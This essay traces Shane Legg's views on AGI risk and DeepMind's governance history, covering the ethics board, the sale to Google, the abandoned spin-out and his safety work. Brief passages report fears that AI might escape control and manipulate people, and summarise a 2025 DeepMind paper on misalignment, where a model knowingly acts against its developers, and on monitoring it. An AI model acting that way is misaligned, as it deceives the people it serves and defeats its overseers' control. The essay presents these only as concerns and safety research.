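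The DeepMind Institute, which Legg heads with Hassabis and Manyika, has published essays that are at least partly about ordinary social questions. One evaluates eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI may cause. In another, Stephen Cave considers how people should want AGI to transform society, and proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope".

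## Legg on danger and control, before and after the sale to Google

Records from the time support Legg's claim that he worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind. The books cover this less than they cover the founders' struggle with Google over control of the technology. In Olson's account, Suleyman led the effort to include a safeguard in the sale, and Legg at first opposed it.

### What Legg said about the danger

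On October 31, 2009, Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of his 43 slides described what he called the Halloween Scenario, set in the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, called this slide the climax of the talk and thought it deserved much attention, though he admitted it might be unfair to single it out. The word "nightmare" comes from Wood's headline; Legg, in the slide's title, called the scenario only a vision.

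Legg gave more detail in 2011 in written answers for a LessWrong series on how experts saw the risks of AI. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put engineered pathogens a close second, though he said he knew little about them.

The interviewer also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the period. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI was badly made, so his overall estimate of the risk must have been lower. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

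Legg suspected that the people who understood a human-level machine would first make it significantly superhuman, and that the machine would start to improve itself only after that. This second stage might go very fast, or it might be impossible if extra computing power brought sharply diminishing returns. If he was right about the first stage, much would depend on who those people were and whom they answered to.

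When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI, Legg said there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

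This is the closest Legg came in the interview to explaining why he helped found a company to build AI when he ranked it first among the century's risks. One reader objected that researchers could study possible designs, and check that they were safe, without trying to build an AGI. This is a good objection, but it assumes that researchers can tell which designs matter before anyone has made one work.

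Legg also saw a danger in publicity. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### Who wanted the board?

Zuckerberg offered to buy DeepMind when the company badly needed money. According to Olson, the founders had tried to build a fashion-advice website and had nearly finished an iPhone game about astronauts racing to the Moon. Facebook had plenty of money, but its motto was "Move fast and break things," and the founders feared that a corporate owner might push AGI in a dangerous direction.

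Suleyman, who had worked with non-profit organisations, suggested a board to oversee what Facebook did with DeepMind's technology. Unlike an ordinary board of directors, which represents the shareholders, this one would have to make sure that the company developed AI safely and ethically. Hassabis and Legg disagreed, but Suleyman eventually persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that DeepMind was for sale only if an ethics and safety board had separate authority over any superintelligence DeepMind might build. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks collapsed.

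Olson doesn't say why Legg resisted or who told her that he did. One possible reason, suggested by his 2011 answers, is that nobody knew how AGI would work, so a board set up in 2013 would have been making rules for a machine its members could not describe. He may also have thought that a board addressed the wrong problem, since deciding who gave the machine its instructions would not make the machine follow them. Or he may have worried that the condition could lose the founders the sale, as it did with Facebook.

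Someone could have any of these reasons and still take the danger very seriously. But the episode suggests that the founder most worried about AGI did not necessarily push hardest for every safeguard.

Mallaby seems to give Suleyman the same leading role, since one reader of his book concluded that Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for a board. In The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his 'poker experience' to negotiate price*, Suleyman says that the founders had to plan for success and that "we can't just have the Google founders using AGI for their own purposes". He was worried about who would own a machine that worked, while Legg, in the 2011 interview, had been more concerned about a machine that people had built badly.

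### The offers and the sale

Olson and Mallaby appear to put the offers in a different order. In Olson's version, the Facebook talks fail, Musk makes an offer, and then Google emails. Machine Heart's *Zuckerberg's Two Mistakes That Let Google Snag DeepMind*, a retelling of Mallaby, says that Larry Page approached Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in early 2013, and that Hassabis, tired of raising money, then negotiated with both Google and Facebook to get the better deal. The order affects how much the founders risked for their board. In Olson's version they turned down a fortune when they had no other buyer, while in Mallaby's they could be firm with Zuckerberg because Page was already interested.

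The board may not have been the only obstacle. Machine Heart lists indifference to AI safety as Zuckerberg's first mistake, but Mallaby also reports that Hassabis rejected him because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

Legg is one of Olson's main sources on why DeepMind had to sell. He recalled that only a few dozen people specialised in deep learning at the time, and that many of them had joined DeepMind. After Hinton's image-recognition program succeeded in 2012, large companies wanted those people. Legg said that well-known figures phoned his researchers unexpectedly and offered to triple their pay. A former employee told Olson that Zuckerberg was one of the callers, and another said that rivals would have torn DeepMind apart if it had not sold.

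Legg was speaking years later, and citing an outside threat makes the decision to sell look better. But the former employees support his account, and the auction for Hinton's team makes the size of the offers easy to believe. Hassabis had his own reasons to sell, since he was tired of raising money and Google could provide far more computing power than a startup could buy.

Musk, already an investor, offered to pay for DeepMind in Tesla shares, according to someone familiar with the deal. The founders found the shares unattractive and did not trust Musk with AGI. Olson attributes this distrust to the founders as a group, so it is unclear how strongly Legg felt it.

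Legg's clearest role in the sale was at the demonstration to Page, where he spoke about robots and language after Hassabis described the Atari program. The program used reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error over hundreds of games as it received numerical rewards for good results. After about two hours of Breakout, it could aim the ball so that one shot broke through several layers of bricks. Olson writes that Legg's wider vision quickly convinced Page and his team. But she takes the scene from *Genius Makers*, so the two books provide only one source for it, including for Page's presence.

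The demonstration was also relevant to a milestone Legg had described in the 2011 interview, when asked what would indicate that human-level AI was within five years. He called the question difficult, but said developers would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one to another. Learning Breakout was a step towards the first ability, but it did not show that the program could apply what it had learned to other games. The wider uses Legg described to Page depended on methods that worked well beyond a single game.

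Hassabis set two conditions for the sale:

- Google must not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, whether to control drones and weapons or to help soldiers in the field.
- Google's leaders must sign an ethics and safety agreement, drafted by lawyers in London, that placed any future AGI from DeepMind under an ethics board.

Nobody had yet decided who would sit on the board. Hassabis and Suleyman intended to choose the members themselves, and Olson doesn't mention Legg having a role in the choice.

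The founders had less bargaining power than they pretended. Suleyman told Google that DeepMind was the best-funded startup in Europe without revenue, and that billionaires including Thiel and Musk backed it. The Times of India reports that he later admitted this was a bluff, since those investors were not necessarily ready to fight for DeepMind's independence. After months of negotiation, Google accepted the board and bought the company for a reported $650 million, well below Zuckerberg's offer.

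### One board meeting and a plan to leave

The board first met about a year after the sale, at the California headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Olson got the list of attendees from a well-informed source. The three founders attended with Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Page, Sundar Pichai, and Kent Walker, the head of Google's legal department. Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also attended. The board was meant to keep Google in check, but six of the ten people at the meeting worked for Google, counting the founders. Olson doesn't report anything Legg said there.

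The meeting went smoothly, but Google soon told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It argued that the board was legally impossible and that some members had conflicts of interest, including Musk, who planned to support other AI projects. Some members found these arguments absurd and suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a profitable technology.

Google had a point about Musk, at least. Musk and Hoffman later backed OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard at SpaceX to double-cross Hassabis. This was close to what Legg had feared in 2011, when he warned that growing alarm about AI might set off an arms race.

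Google offered the founders more independence to make up for the lost board. It was preparing to reorganise itself as Alphabet, a parent company whose divisions would have their own budgets and boards. Legg told Olson that the founders wanted to keep some control, and to have enough freedom to act if very powerful AGI ever became a threat. By then, at least as he remembered it, he supported the purpose of the board he had once resisted.

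The founders discussed the arrangement with Page and other executives for eighteen months. DeepMind then received no new legal status when Alphabet was formed. More than two years after the sale, Google proposed making DeepMind an "Alphabet company" that would report its own profits and losses, but later withdrew that offer as well.

During this period the founders met every few weeks in a London bar. Suleyman worried that AI might escape control and manipulate people, or cost so many jobs that a mob with pitchforks would march on the office. Hassabis planned to pause once AGI was near and ask the world's best scientists to work out how to contain it. He suggested the mathematician Terence Tao as one. Suleyman objected that Hassabis relied too much on numbers and theory, and said AI would be safe only if people governed it.

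Olson does not report Legg's view in this argument, although he had thought about the question longer than the other founders. His 2011 answers suggest some sympathy with Hassabis, since both men expected the most useful safety work to become possible only when researchers could examine something close to AGI. Legg probably did speak in these meetings, and Olson's sources probably just remembered the dispute between the other two.

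The most ambitious version of the spin-out plan came next. Google would keep part of DeepMind, give it billions of dollars over ten years and have an exclusive licence to use its inventions. Pichai signed a letter of intent, which Hassabis took as proof that Google was serious, although such letters are not legally binding. The founders wanted a new legal form, a "global interest company", that would work more like a branch of the United Nations than a business. Two boards would run it:

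| Board | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Operating board | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman; Page, Pichai and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin; three independent directors | Oversee daily business by majority vote |
| Board of trustees | Six independent people, whose names and decisions would be public | Hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission |

Neither side would have controlled the operating board. Even voting together, the three founders would have needed two of the three independent directors to outvote Google. The trustees were therefore the more important safeguard, and the founders looked for very prominent people to fill the role. They invited Barack Obama, as well as a former vice-president and a former CIA director. According to Olson's source, several accepted.

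Apart from his seat, Legg has almost no specific part in the plan. In Olson's telling, Hassabis and Suleyman hired the investment bankers, presented the plan to more than 300 employees at a retreat in Scotland in May 2017, and told them to keep it secret. Some staff used the code name "watermelon", or discussed the plan only on encrypted messaging services. Mallaby names his chapter on this period "Project Mario".

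Managers kept telling staff that the separation was six months away. Nobody could explain how DeepMind would enforce the new rules, such as whether it could sue if Google used its AI for military purposes. Employees were asked to draft guidelines against using AI for "bad purposes", but nobody could say exactly what those were. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. The merger with Google Brain two years later tied DeepMind more closely to the rest of the company.

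### Legg's work on safety

Olson explains that researchers use "ethics" for the harm AI does now and "safety" for possible catastrophes later. Legg worked on safety. Olson's staffing figures cover only ethics. She writes that when DeepMind had nearly a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics, and only two of those did academic research. Because these figures leave out safety, they don't show that DeepMind did little about the dangers its founders talked about, though her account could leave that impression. On safety, she writes that Tallinn, as an investor, pressed DeepMind to hire people who would work on aligning AI with human values.

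A 2023 profile in TIME gives Legg a much more central role. It reports that he had led the company's technical AGI safety team, which tries to ensure that powerful systems do what their developers intend and don't develop harmful goals of their own. He had been chief scientist since the company's founding and took his present title after the merger that April. He had also started an internal community for people interested in AGI, with about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff. TIME adds that Legg keeps a low profile, which may be one reason the books cover so little of this work.

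Legg also told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. Legg described these conversations as a test as well as a warning. He said that many people found such ideas "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how comfortable applicants were with thinking beyond the current state of the art. This would have brought in people who took the danger seriously, but it would probably also have put off some who thought the idea of AGI was mistaken and whose doubts might have been useful.

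By 2023 Legg was fairly optimistic. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making AGI behave as intended. He argued that later research had dealt with many of the difficulties that early writers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not changed their views in response.

Legg's 70% chance of a solution is less comforting beside his forecast of AGI. If the two were independent, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and a 30% chance of no solution by then would mean a 15% chance of AGI without a solution. They aren't independent, since faster progress towards AGI would leave less time for safety research but also give researchers better systems to study. So 15% is only a rough guide, but it is high for something that Legg thought could end in extinction.

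Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, told TIME that risks as enormous as those Legg acknowledges justify halting development. Legg replied, in effect, that developers could get it right and that an ethical superintelligence could make the world much better. That is a reason to build one eventually, but not by 2028. In 2026 he moved slightly towards the critics, saying that slowing the release of frontier models was worth considering.

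Legg also co-wrote a much longer statement on safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2025. The paper divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions), honest mistakes, and harms from the interaction of many people and systems. It concentrates on the first two. To guard against misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well, and restricting and monitoring it in case the training fails.

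The paper assumes that AGI will come from something like current machine-learning methods. This largely removes the difficulty Legg described in 2011, when he thought researchers could not make a machine safe without knowing what kind it would be. If AGI works differently, much of that difficulty will return.
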